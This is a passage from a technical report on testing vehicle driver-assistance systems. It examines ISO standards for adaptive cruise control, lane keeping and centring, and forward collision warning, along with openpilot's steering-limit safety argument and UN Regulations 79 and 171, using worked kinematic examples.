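All four tests use a single car with ACC, but on a busy motorway several may follow one another. If each car reacts slightly late and then brakes slightly harder than the one in front, light braking at the head of the line can force cars further back to stop. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if such disturbances die out instead of growing.

Tordeux and colleagues worked out when this happens for several mathematical models of car-following. In one model common in ACC, the line is string stable only if the time gap is more than twice the system's delay. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the gap must exceed 1 second, so ISO's 0.8-second minimum is too short. With a delay of 1 second, even a 1.5-second setting would be too short. These results are theoretical, and a real controller can partly compensate by anticipating. They also cite a 2019 experiment in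 which ACC systems already on sale were not string stable. They add that the limits on acceleration and jerk can themselves make a line of cars less stable, because a car that isn't allowed to brake harder has to brake for longer.

### Why ACC may ignore a stopped car

ISO's exemption for stationary and slow-moving objects covers anything whose speed along the subject vehicle's centreline is less than 1 metre per second or 10% of the subject vehicle's speed, whichever is greater. For a car at 36 metres per second (130 km/h), the exemption covers anything slower than 3.6 metres per second (about 13 km/h), which can easily include the tail of a crawling traffic jam.

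The exemption depends on an object's speed along the subject vehicle's centreline, so it also covers a lorry crossing the road at a right angle, which has no speed in that direction however fast it is going.

The clause gives no reason for the exemption, but the likely reason is that early radars had trouble with stationary echoes. They measured direction coarsely and generally could not measure height. At 100 metres, a beam 3 degrees wide covers more than 5 metres, which is wider than a lane, so a car stopped under a gantry and the gantry itself could look much the same to the radar. If the radar had already tracked a vehicle while it was moving, the system had identified it as a vehicle, so ISO can expect a full-range system to stop behind it.

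Measurement errors may explain why the threshold rises with speed. The system calculates an object's speed over the ground by subtracting the closing speed from the car's own speed. If the car's speed reading is 3% too high at 30 metres per second, every stationary object seems to be moving forward at nearly 1 metre per second. A sign 15 degrees to one side produces a similar error if the software ignores the angle, because the closing speed is only 97% of the car's speed.

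This reasoning was sound for the sensors of 2002, but it has become weaker as cameras and finer radars have spread. Yet ISO has widened the exemption, which covered only stationary targets in the first edition and included slow-moving ones by 2018. ISO repeats the exemption word for word in the scope of the draft fourth edition.

The standard allows a system to respond to stationary cars, and a maker with good enough sensors can build one that does. If the system is designed not to respond to them, the maker must tell the driver "at least by a statement in the vehicle owner's manual". A dashboard warning is optional, and someone who rents the car or buys it second-hand may never open the manual. The requirement also mentions only stationary targets, so read literally, it doesn't oblige a maker to disclose that its system ignores slow-moving ones.

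### An example at 30 metres per second

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with ACC set to the shortest permitted time gap, 0.8 seconds, follows 24 metres behind the vehicle ahead. The system need not respond to anything moving slower than 3 metres per second.

If the system does respond to a stopped car, it may brake at an average of 3.5 metres per second squared. From 30 metres per second, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 900 ÷ 7 = 129 metres. Under the jerk limit, the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up, which adds about 21 metres. A delay of 0.5 to 1 second before braking starts adds another 15 to 30 metres. Braking harder below 20 metres per second, as ISO allows, would shorten the total by less than 20 metres. The car therefore needs to recognise the stopped vehicle from roughly 150 to 180 metres away.

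The first edition requires a detection range of only 66 metres for this car. If the car started braking at 3.5 metres per second squared at that distance, it would still be travelling at about 21 metres per second (75 km/h) when it reached the stopped vehicle. So even without false echoes, a sensor that just met the requirement could not have made ACC safe for approaching a stationary queue at this speed. Many current sensors have a much longer range, but the system must also determine reliably at that distance that the object is a vehicle and is in its lane.

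The limits also matter when the car is following a moving vehicle. If the vehicle 24 metres ahead makes an emergency stop at 8.8 metres per second squared and ACC immediately brakes at 3.5, the cars collide after 3 seconds at a closing speed of 57 km/h. With a 2.2-second gap they still collide, at about 32 km/h. The driver or the AEB has to supply the extra braking.

### When the vehicle ahead changes lanes

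The exemption is most dangerous in a cut-out, when the vehicle ACC has been following suddenly moves out of the lane and reveals a stopped one. ACC has never tracked the stopped vehicle, so it may ignore that vehicle and, with nothing left to follow, return to the set speed. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a higher set speed, and the stopped vehicle is 80 metres away. At a constant speed, the car would reach it in 4 seconds. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it gets there in 3.4 seconds, travelling at 97 km/h.

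In January 2018, a Tesla Model S in Culver City, California, was driving on Autopilot, which combines ACC with lane centring, behind another vehicle. When that vehicle changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and hit a parked fire engine. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, and to a design that let the driver disengage from driving. The crash shows that a driver may not step in when ACC does not brake for a stopped vehicle, though one crash cannot show how often this happens.

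None of ISO's four tests includes a cut-out. Humanetics' *Test Scenario Overview* (2020), a summary by a maker of test equipment, describes one in Euro NCAP's tests for highway assistance systems. The subject vehicle travels at 70 or 90 km/h, and the vehicle in front pulls out at a time to collision of 3 seconds, revealing a stationary dummy car. In another test, the subject vehicle travels at 80 to 130 km/h and approaches a dummy car moving ahead of it at 20 km/h, which is fast enough to fall outside ISO's exemption.

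*Will it stop?* (2026) describes track tests that compare ACC with AEB in production cars. The cars approached a stationary dummy car at different speeds and with different sideways overlaps, and some runs took place at night. Other runs varied the distance between a lead vehicle and the dummy. A run counted as a success only if the system stopped the car before it reached the dummy, without help from the safety driver. A cone beside the track marked where the driver should step in to protect the equipment. The cone's position therefore affects the result, because a system that would have braked very late scores the same as one that would not have braked at all.

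A laboratory that adds such runs to the ISO tests also needs to record which system stopped the car. Testers can switch AEB off for some runs if the car allows it. Otherwise, they can check whether the deceleration averaged well over 5 metres per second squared for 2 seconds. That exceeds ISO's limit for ACC at any speed, so the braking almost certainly came from AEB.

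## Testing lane keeping and lane centring (ISO 11270 and ISO 21717)

ISO 11270 covers lane keeping assistance, which makes brief steering corrections, and ISO 21717 covers continuous lane centring. A steering error can take a car out of its lane in less than one second, whereas the driver often has a few seconds to notice when ACC fails to slow. ISO therefore limits how strongly a system may steer, as well as testing whether it keeps the car in its lane. Many cars have both systems, so a laboratory testing lane keeping assistance must switch off lane centring first, or it may record a pass for the wrong system.

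### Brief corrections under ISO 11270

Under ISO 11270, a system that is switched on is either in stand-by or active. It becomes active once it has located the car relative to the visible lane markings and met any other criteria the maker has chosen, such as the type of line (solid or dashed). "Active" means ready to steer, so a system can stay active for many kilometres without steering.

The system must work at speeds from 20 to 30 metres per second (72 to 108 km/h), or up to the car's top speed if that is lower. A pass therefore doesn't show how the system behaves at 60 km/h on a country road.

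#### Time to line crossing

A system can estimate how urgent a drift is from the time to line crossing (TTLC). The simplest calculation divides the car's distance from the lane boundary by the rate of departure, which is the car's speed at right angles to the boundary. ISO places the boundary at the centre of the painted line.

Suppose the front tyre is 0.4 metres from the boundary and the car is drifting towards it at 0.5 metres per second. The TTLC is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 seconds. At a road speed of 25 metres per second, the car points only about 1 degree away from the lane's direction. To stop the drift exactly at the boundary, the car needs a steady sideways acceleration of 0.5² ÷ (2 × 0.4), or about 0.3 metres per second squared, which most drivers would barely feel.

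The simple formula overestimates TTLC at the start of a bend. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.85 metres on each side. If it drives straight on at 25 metres per second where the road begins to curve with a radius of 500 metres, it accelerates sideways relative to the lane at 25² ÷ 500 = 1.25 metres per second squared. After half a second, the formula gives a TTLC of 1.1 seconds, but the car will cross the boundary in less than 0.7 seconds. A system that estimates the curvature ahead can avoid this error.

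#### Limits on the correction

ISO limits the sideways acceleration caused by a lane keeping action to 3 metres per second squared. It limits sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over any half second. The acceleration limit is a requirement ("shall"), but the jerk limit is only a recommendation ("should"), so a buyer who wants the jerk limit to be binding has to write it into the contract.

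Some systems turn the car by braking the wheels on one side, which also slows it down. ISO allows a lane keeping action to slow the car at up to 3 metres per second squared. If the deceleration exceeds 1 metre per second squared, the action may not reduce the car's speed by more than 5 metres per second. When the system returns to stand-by, it must reduce its steering gradually.

#### The straight and curved tests

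In the straight-road test, the car approaches the lane boundary at a set rate of departure and the system has to correct its path. The system passes if the outer edges of the tyres cross the boundary by no more than a maximum offset, so a car can cross the line slightly and still pass. The full text of the standard gives the departure rate and the maximum offset.

The offset affects how late a system can act. If the system waits until the tyre reaches the boundary at 0.5 metres per second and then corrects at 1 metre per second squared, the tyre goes 12.5 centimetres past the boundary. Steering earlier would avoid this but also produce more unwanted corrections when a driver deliberately drives close to the line.

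A steering robot can produce the drift accurately, but it must then release the wheel. Turning the wheel has to override the system, so a robot that kept to its programmed path could suppress the correction that the drift should trigger.

In the curve test, the car enters a bend and must stay within the offset for a minimum time after entry. The full text specifies that time and limits how quickly the track's curvature may change, because a sudden change from a straight to a bend would require infinite jerk. At 30 metres per second, a car needs a sideways acceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared to follow a bend with a radius of 500 metres. Reaching that acceleration steadily at the recommended jerk limit takes 0.36 seconds, during which the car travels 11 metres.

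A pass shows only that the tyres stayed within the offset. A separate standard, ISO 22735, *Road vehicles — Test method to evaluate the performance of lane-keeping assistance systems* (2021), lists measurements of how the system kept them there, including when the warning and the steering began, the car's sideways speed, its greatest yaw rate and sideways acceleration, and the time and distance left before the line. A laboratory can use these to distinguish a system that corrected the drift early from one that only just stayed within the limit.

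The planned revision of ISO 11270 would classify lane keeping systems, because those now on the market address more kinds of accident than they did in 2014. It would also cover departures that a system predicts as well as those it detects. If the published text keeps the classes, a purchase agreement will have to name the class as well as the edition.

### Continuous steering under ISO 21717

ISO 21717 has two active states, "longit" (without steering) and "longit-lat" (with steering). A car can therefore stop steering while ACC continues to work. A driver who notices that the car is still keeping its gap may assume it is still following the lane. In every run, testers should record what the display shows when the steering stops, and how soon it does so.

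ISO 21717 has a separate clause on driver monitoring, whereas the driver interface clause in ISO 11270 does not mention it. The difference makes sense, because ISO 21717 covers systems meant to leave the driver with less to do. The full text sets out what the monitoring must achieve. Judging by the contents list, the performance test covers only steering, so a laboratory has to check the monitoring separately.

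#### Steering by the vehicles ahead

ISO allows a lane centring system to follow an estimated lane as well as a marked one. The system can estimate the lane from the positions of vehicles ahead, including those in other lanes. Estimating the lane is useful in slow traffic. At 5 metres per second with a time gap of 0.8 seconds, the vehicle in front is only 4 metres away and hides most of the lane markings.

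A system that relies only on the vehicle ahead may follow it when it drifts towards the hard shoulder or takes an exit. The system can use vehicles in neighbouring lanes as a check, because they are unlikely to all swerve together. The contents list shows no separate test for this, so a laboratory should add runs in which the lead vehicle leaves a faintly marked lane while another vehicle stays in the neighbouring lane.

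#### The curve test

In the ISO 21717 test, the car drives at a set speed round a curved track while the laboratory records its path. As in ISO 11270, the track's curvature may not change faster than a set rate. The standard also limits the sideways acceleration and jerk that the steering may cause. Its full text gives these values, the test speed and the pass criterion.

The sideways acceleration needed in a bend is the square of the speed divided by the radius. With a limit of 3 metres per second squared, the tightest bend a car can follow at 30 metres per second has a radius of 300 metres. At 130 km/h, the minimum radius is 435 metres. In a tighter bend, the system has to slow the car, stop steering or let the car leave the lane. Because the car may slow down, a test report should give its speed throughout the bend, not only on entry.

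The draft second edition makes few changes to the scope. ISO's text for public comment uses ISO/SAE PAS 22736:2021, the ISO version of the SAE levels, to define the higher levels of automation that the standard excludes. It also adds a note that refers readers to ISO 21202 for lane changes. The abstract in ISO's catalogue still cites the 2016 SAE document. The new edition may also change the test values, so a laboratory should compare the two editions clause by clause once ISO publishes the new one.

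### openpilot and the argument from steering limits

The limits on acceleration and jerk matter most when a neural network determines the steering. openpilot, open-source software from the US company comma.ai, is an example of how engineers can apply these limits. It adds ACC and lane centring to cars already on sale. Its neural network computes a path from camera images, and a separate device called the panda connects the software to the car's control network.

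The panda runs a small program with fixed rules. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda passes control messages to the car only while the driver has cruise control on, and stops as soon as the driver presses the brake. It also limits what the messages may contain, so it would block a sudden command from the network for full steering lock.

#### Where 0.9 seconds comes from

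comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For the second, comma.ai uses the limits in ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, and it calculates that the sideways limits allow a deviation of 1 metre after 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation.

The page doesn't show the calculation, but the ISO values give the same result. The average jerk over half a second is the change in acceleration divided by 0.5. A limit of 5 metres per second cubed therefore allows the acceleration to change by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres per second squared within any half second. The limit applies only to the average, so the whole change can happen at once.

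Suppose a car is driving straight and the system suddenly steers as hard as it may:

- For the first 0.5 seconds, the sideways acceleration is 2.5 metres per second squared. The car moves ½ × 2.5 × 0.5² = 0.31 metres and reaches a sideways speed of 1.25 metres per second.
- After that, the jerk limit would allow more, but the acceleration limit of 3 metres per second squared applies. After a further time *t*, the deviation is 0.31 + 1.25*t* + 1.5*t*² metres.
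- The deviation reaches 1 metre when *t* is 0.38 seconds, which is 0.88 seconds after the start.

If the jerk limit applied at every instant rather than as an average, the acceleration would have to build up gradually and the car would take noticeably longer, 1.1 seconds, to deviate by a metre. ISO 11270 only recommends the jerk limit, and if a designer ignored it, the car would take 0.82 seconds.

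comma.ai has borrowed these limits from the standard for lane keeping assistance, although openpilot steers continuously and so resembles the systems in ISO 21717. The choice is reasonable as far as the numbers go, because the UN rules for continuous steering use the same two values. But a brief correction normally ends within a few seconds, whereas continuous steering exposes the driver to a possible error for the whole journey.

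#### Why comma.ai thinks the network does not matter

comma.ai argues in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver may never rely on the car to take an action or keep one up. The driver may rely on it only not to do certain things, such as jerk the wheel or keep acting after a press of the brake pedal. The panda enforces those prohibitions, so comma.ai concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. It invites users to modify the network as they like, provided that they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

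Part of this argument is strong, because the panda's limit holds whatever the network produces, even for images unlike any in its training data. Engineers can read a short rule-based program line by line, and a laboratory can test it without the network by sending the most extreme commands and measuring how far the car has moved after 0.9 seconds. The test should cover several speeds, because the same steering angle produces roughly nine times as much sideways acceleration at 30 metres per second as at 10.

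#### When the driver reacts late

A deviation of 1 metre is too much for many lanes. In the lane used earlier, with 0.85 metres on each side of the car, the tyres reach the boundary after about 0.8 seconds. By then the car is moving sideways, and it continues to do so until the driver has steered back. The table assumes that the driver takes over at the time shown and immediately steers back with a firm lateral acceleration of 5 metres per second squared.

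| Driver takes over after | Deviation at that moment | Sideways speed | Greatest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m | 1.3 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 0.88 s | 1.0 m | 2.4 m/s | 1.6 m |
| 1.5 s | 3.1 m | 4.3 m/s | 4.9 m |

To stay in the lane, the driver has to respond within about two-thirds of a second. A driver holding the wheel may manage this because they feel it turn, but one with their hands in their lap probably won't. After 1.5 seconds the car has moved sideways by most of a lane's width, even though the system never exceeded either limit.

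Switching the system off doesn't undo the error. After 0.88 seconds of maximum steering at 30 metres per second, the car points 4 to 5 degrees away from the lane. If the steering then returns to centre, the car continues in that direction and leaves the lane.

#### When the system misses a curve

The limits restrict how much a lane centring system can steer, but the system can also cause a crash by failing to steer. If openpilot is following a bend of 500 metres' radius at 30 metres per second when the network stops detecting the lane and the steering returns to centre, the car leaves the lane in just under a second. In a bend of 300 metres' radius at the same speed, it leaves in 0.75 seconds, sooner than it would on a straight road with the worst steering error the limits allow.

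The jerk limit hardly helps here. On the gentler bend, the steering has been producing a lateral acceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared. The averaged limit allows a change of 2.5 metres per second squared in half a second, so a sudden drop to zero would be within it. ISO 11270 also requires the steering to fade out, which would give the driver more time, but not much more if the bend continues.

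"Doing nothing" is therefore safe only while the driver is ready to steer. The claim by comma.ai correctly describes who is responsible at Level 2, but it is false about what will happen to the car in a bend. "Functional safety" also covers only hazards from malfunctions. Missing a faded line is not a malfunction, so the claim leaves out the errors that are most likely with machine-learning perception.

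comma.ai doesn't hide the dependence on the driver. *Safety* describes driver alertness as "necessary, but not sufficient", and openpilot comes with no warranty of fitness for any purpose. comma.ai also bans users from its servers if they weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering. The monitoring therefore carries much of the safety argument, and an assessor should examine it as carefully as the steering limits.

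### UN Regulations 79 and 171

Under the UN rules, steering assistance needs type approval. UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment, classes lane keeping assistance as a "corrective steering function" and continuous steering as an "automatically commanded steering function". The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", which give sustained support for both steering and speed control.

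Regulations 79 and 171 overlap. A maker can have lane centring approved under Regulation 79 even if the car controls its speed at the same time. Regulation 171 then applies only if the maker declares the steering to be part of a driver control assistance system. Two cars that feel the same to drive can therefore be approved under different rules, so an assessor should ask for the approval certificate rather than infer the regulation from the function. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, an amendment adapting Regulation 79 to Regulation 171 took effect on 22 September 2024, the same day as Regulation 171.

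Regulation 79 has specific requirements for each use. UNECE wrote Regulation 171 more generally so that manufacturers could introduce functions that the older rules did not allow. The manufacturer declares what the system can do, and the approval authority audits the design and requires tests on tracks and public roads. This approach suits new technology better, but the result depends more on the manufacturer's documents and the authority's judgement.

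#### Steering limits in law

Regulation 171 lets the maker choose the greatest sideways acceleration at which the system must hold the lane, up to 3 metres per second squared for cars and vans and 2.5 for buses and lorries. It also sets a binding limit of 5 metres per second cubed on the averaged jerk. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms.

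A car or van may exceed 3 metres per second squared if the driver gets a visual indication of the situation, no inattention warning is in progress, the vehicle stays controllable and it is not above the speed limit. So even under the regulation, the calculation that gives 0.9 seconds is not always the worst case.

UNECE also requires the system to adapt its speed to the road's curvature. If the car starts to cross a line unintentionally at the limits of what the system can do, the system must avoid a sudden loss of steering and keep helping as far as possible. This suggests that doing nothing is not always safe. The maker must also show that the driver can control the car after a failure, taking into account how long the driver may need to react. No single reaction time fits every case, and the time allowed should be different for a driver whose hands are off the wheel.

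#### Monitoring the driver

UN Regulation 171 requires the system to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The standard version of openpilot also monitors both, but *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* accepts modified versions that monitor only one, "as long as Tesla does". Such a version would not meet the regulation.

Under the original version of Regulation 171, if the car is travelling above 10 km/h and the driver has had both hands off the wheel for 5 seconds, the system must prompt the driver to put them back. The system may wait up to 5 seconds more if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away, the warnings become stronger in stages. The table gives the latest time for each stage and how far a car travels by then at 30 metres per second.

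| Time since the driver looked away | Required response | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | Instruction to take over the steering | 390 m |
| 18 s | Start of an automatic safe stop | 540 m |

A driver can look away for almost 5 seconds without getting a warning, but by comma.ai's calculation, the fastest permitted steering error takes the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds. The monitoring is useful against long periods of inattention, but it cannot ensure that the driver is looking when the system makes a mistake.

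A driver can count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated glances away but lets them choose how. A laboratory should therefore test a driver who alternates between the road and a phone, as well as one who looks away once. If the system automatically stops the car more than once because the driver is unresponsive, it must stay unavailable until the car is next started.

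UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver who seems engaged is thinking about something else. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign organisation, makes the same point in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) and adds that people become less attentive as a system improves. UNECE also acknowledges that risk, but the two organisations disagree about whether warnings are an adequate response.

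#### Hands-off driving and the latest amendments

The original Regulation 171 required systems to issue hands-on requests. The first set of amendments, the 01 series, allows a system to omit these requests in some conditions and to start manoeuvres itself, as UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) proposed. The series became binding on 26 September 2025, six months after the United Nations notified the countries concerned (United Nations, 2025).

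UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft 02 series in January 2026. ETSC describes it as allowing system-initiated manoeuvres, such as overtaking, with hands off on motorways and hands on elsewhere, including in cities. In the discussion recorded with UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked whether any evidence showed that the earlier series were safe enough, and Norway's worried that the new functions came too close to automated driving. The chair of the task force that wrote the draft replied that each series was meant to add uses, not correct safety deficiencies, but did not supply the evidence China had asked for.

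The June vote still went ahead, and UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists the 02 series among the adopted amendments. If the same six-month notice applies, the series would not yet be binding in early December 2026. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), a list of late changes to the series' text, sets 1 September 2029 as a date from which countries need not accept certain type approvals, presumably those granted under earlier series.

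The working party also sent a supplement to the 01 series to a vote in November 2026. The proposal, UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), would let a system omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. These have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions. The system would have to prompt the driver to hold the wheel at least 7 seconds before such a road ended, or about 250 metres at 130 km/h. This gives the driver time before a boundary the system can predict, but no extra time if the network misreads a bend, when a driver with hands off the wheel has to take hold of it before correcting the path.

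The 05 series of amendments to Regulation 79, proposed in UNECE's *UN R79* (2026), would mainly extend the regulation to vehicles that drive themselves. From 1 September 2027, countries would no longer have to accept new approvals under the earlier series.

The European Union may allow more than the UN rules do. In April, ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that an EU committee could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads after a single national approval. The system is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", since renamed "Tesla Assisted Driving". According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, member states may vote on it on 15 December.

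## Testing forward collision warning (ISO 15623)

A collision warning has no effect until the driver reacts to it, so ISO 15623 deals mainly with when to warn and which vehicle to warn about. The current edition (ISO, 2013) requires the system to detect vehicles ahead, determine their position and motion relative to the subject vehicle, measure the subject vehicle's speed, and warn the driver when a vehicle in its path becomes a danger.

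*Robust Range Estimation with a Monocular Camera for Vision-Based Forward Collision Warning* describes single-camera systems that warn when the time to collision (TTC) falls below a threshold. They can estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead from its width in the image. Because this width is inversely proportional to distance, small errors in measuring it matter at long range. If a car 100 metres away is 22 pixels wide, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by 4 to 5 metres.

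### Curves and classes

The standard covers rear-end collisions with cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles on roads with curve radii over 125 metres. It sorts systems into three classes by the tightest curve they can handle. The radii and cut-in distances in this table come from the first edition, ISO (2002). The last column shows the sideways distance from the line straight ahead of the car to a vehicle 50 metres ahead on the curve.

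| Class | Tightest curve radius | Must detect a vehicle cutting in from | Sideways distance at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 500 m | 10 m or closer | 2.5 m |
| II | 250 m | 7.5 m or closer | 5.0 m |
| III | 125 m | 5 m or closer | 9.9 m |

The 2013 edition requires only Classes II and III to estimate the car's path. A Class I system can instead search a wider zone, which includes more of the next lane. For a buyer whose cars will mostly use motorways, Class I may meet the stated requirements but still give more unwanted warnings.

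### Which warnings are mandatory

The first edition of ISO 15623 required both an early, preliminary warning and a later collision warning. In the 2013 edition, ISO says only that a system "may" give the preliminary one. The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 33577-2017* adapts the 2013 text and changes some of its values, but still requires both warnings. A system that gives only the collision warning could therefore conform to the ISO standard and fail the Chinese one.

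According to Standardland's *ISO 15623* (2009), a Czech summary of an earlier draft of the revision, the collision warning must include a sound or something the driver can feel, and a light is optional. The light should be red and in the driver's main line of sight, and the sound should be the loudest warning in the car. The light for a preliminary warning is yellow or amber.

The system may also brake briefly to get the driver's attention. ISO calls this warning braking and does not count it as controlling the car to reduce the severity of a crash. The draft limits how long the braking lasts, how hard it is and how much it slows the car. Testers should record all three, or they may mistake automatic emergency braking (AEB) for warning braking.

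The system is only required to work over a fairly narrow range of speeds. It must work from 11.2 metres per second (40 km/h) or lower, up to at least 27.8 metres per second (100 km/h) or the car's top speed, whichever is less. A conforming system could therefore be in stand-by for most of a journey on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h. The system must also handle closing speeds up to at least 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

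ISO 15623 makes warnings for stationary vehicles optional. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensor has never detected it moving faster than 4.2 metres per second (15 km/h), so the definition includes vehicles creeping along at the back of a queue. If the sensor detected the vehicle moving faster before it stopped, the system must warn. ISO 15622 contains a similar exemption for ACC, so a car can conform to both standards and still neither slow down nor warn its driver as it approaches a stopped queue.

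Some other tests fill this gap. According to *Front crash prevention*, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates warnings for a stopped car, motorcycle and semitrailer. The car and motorcycle targets are in the centre of the lane in some runs and to one side in others.

### The warning distance

To be useful, a warning has to come while the driver still has room to react and brake. If the vehicle ahead is braking to a stop, the distance needed is

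*D* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*ₜ²/(2*a*ₜ)

where *v* is the subject vehicle's speed, *T* the driver's reaction time and *a* the subject vehicle's deceleration, and *v*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the target vehicle's speed and deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver brakes. The other two give the difference between the braking distances.

Suppose a car is travelling at 27.8 metres per second towards a stopped car, and the driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. These values are illustrative. The car covers 33 metres during the reaction and 64 metres while braking, so the driver needs the warning about 98 metres away, at a TTC of 3.5 seconds. A slower reaction changes the result considerably:

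| Reaction time | Distance needed | TTC at that distance | Impact speed if the warning came at 98 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 98 m | 3.5 s | The car just stops in time |
| 1.5 s | 106 m | 3.8 s | 36 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 120 m | 4.3 s | 59 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 134 m | 4.8 s | 75 km/h |

A 0.3-second delay leads to a crash at 36 km/h because the car needs another 8 metres to stop, and braking removes the most speed per metre at the end of a stop. The assumed braking rate matters even more. A driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds but brakes at 3.6 metres per second squared needs 141 metres to stop.

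This example lies outside what ISO requires, since the car ahead is stationary and the closing speed is above 20 metres per second.

If the target vehicle is moving at a steady speed, the same reasoning applies to the closing speed *v*ᵣ. The distance is *v*ᵣ*T* + *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*), and dividing by *v*ᵣ gives the TTC at which the driver needs the warning, *T* + *v*ᵣ/(2*a*). This TTC rises with closing speed, so no single threshold suits every approach. *Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems* describes an experiment with a preliminary warning at a TTC of 3 to 5 seconds and a full warning below 3 seconds. For the illustrative driver above, a warning at 3 seconds is early enough to avoid a collision at closing speeds up to about 78 km/h. With the same warning at 100 km/h, the car would hit a stopped vehicle at 47 km/h, unless the driver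 had already responded to the preliminary warning.

The following distance needed to avoid a collision depends on how hard the vehicle ahead brakes. *Forward Collision Warning Strategy Based on Millimeter-Wave Radar and Visual Fusion* calculates its minimum distance by assuming that both vehicles brake at about the same rate. If they start at the same speed, their braking distances cancel, leaving only the 33 metres of reaction distance. If the target vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the subject vehicle at 6, the minimum rises to 49 metres. Many drivers follow more closely than that, and a system that always allowed for this difference in braking would warn them continuously. To avoid this, the system has to wait until the vehicle ahead slows.

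The CAMP Linear algorithm calculates a warning distance from the current speeds and accelerations of both vehicles. According to *Context-Aware Target Classification with Hybrid Gaussian Process prediction for Cooperative Vehicle Safety* (2022), the software repeats the calculation, for example every 100 milliseconds, and warns when the actual distance is less than the calculated one.

ISO also reverses this calculation to define a required deceleration, which is how hard the car must brake to avoid contact in the distance left after the driver reacts. In the example, it is 6 metres per second squared at 98 metres and 8.3 at 80 metres, which is close to the limit on a dry track. A designer can set the warning to trigger at a chosen required deceleration.

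An outside assessor usually can't inspect the warning timing a carmaker has chosen, because most carmakers do not disclose the details of their safety algorithms (*Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms*, 2022). The assessor has to infer the timing from track runs at several closing speeds.

### The detection zone

The first test checks where the system can detect a vehicle. In the first edition, the furthest distance is calculated from the warning formula for a stopped vehicle, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 3.6 metres per second squared. A system that works up to 27.8 metres per second needs a range of 149 metres, and one that works up to 30 metres per second needs 170 metres. The first edition of the ACC standard required only 66 metres at 30 metres per second. The current values are in the full text of the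 2013 edition.

At its far end, the detection zone must be as wide as the lane and extend from 0.2 to 1.1 metres above the road. The system must measure the distance to objects at least as far away as the car travels in 0.4 seconds at its minimum operating speed. If that speed is 11.2 metres per second, this distance is 4.5 metres. For closer objects, down to 2 metres away, the system only has to detect that they are there.

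Standardland describes how testers place a reflector with an echo like a motorcycle's at four positions at the far limit and four at the cut-in distance, then check detection at closer points too. A moving test is more realistic, but the draft allows a static one. A static pass shows that the sensor can detect the reflector, but does not show whether the software would identify it as a threat at 100 km/h.

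### Warning distance and accuracy

The first edition of ISO 15623 tested only accuracy, meaning how closely the actual warning distance matched the one the maker had designed. The tolerance was 1 metre or 5%. A system designed to warn far too late would therefore pass if it was late by the same amount every time. The 2013 edition's test clause covers both the warning distance and its accuracy.

In the Standardization Administration of China's version of the distance test, the target vehicle travels at 8 metres per second and the subject vehicle approaches at 20. The warning must come while the vehicles are at least a calculated distance apart. For the illustrative driver, that distance would be 26 metres. But the speeds have tolerances of 1 and 2 metres per second respectively, so the closing speed could range from 9 to 15 metres per second, and the required distance from 18 to 37 metres.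 Testers should therefore recalculate the required distance from the speeds measured in each run.

To test the accuracy of the warning distance, the car drives towards the target at a constant speed, 20 metres per second in the Chinese version. Testers record the time when the car is at a known distance from the target and the time when the warning starts. If the target is stationary, the known distance is 100 metres and the warning starts 2.1 seconds later, the warning distance is 100 − 20 × 2.1 = 58 metres. A 5% tolerance would then be 2.9 metres. If the software recalculates every 100 milliseconds, the car can travel 2 metres of that before the next calculation.

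Another Chinese standard, JT/T 883-2014, sets fixed limits. *A Novel V2V Cooperative Collision Warning System Using UWB/DR for Intelligent Vehicles* reproduces two of its three tests. In both, the subject vehicle travels at 72 km/h and starts 150 metres from the other car. If the other car is parked, the warning must come before the TTC falls to 2.7 seconds. If it is moving at 32 km/h, the limit is 2.1 seconds. At a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, a warning exactly at the limit leaves the driver 1.0 second to react in the first test and 1.2 seconds in the second, so a system can pass even if only a quick driver could brake in time.

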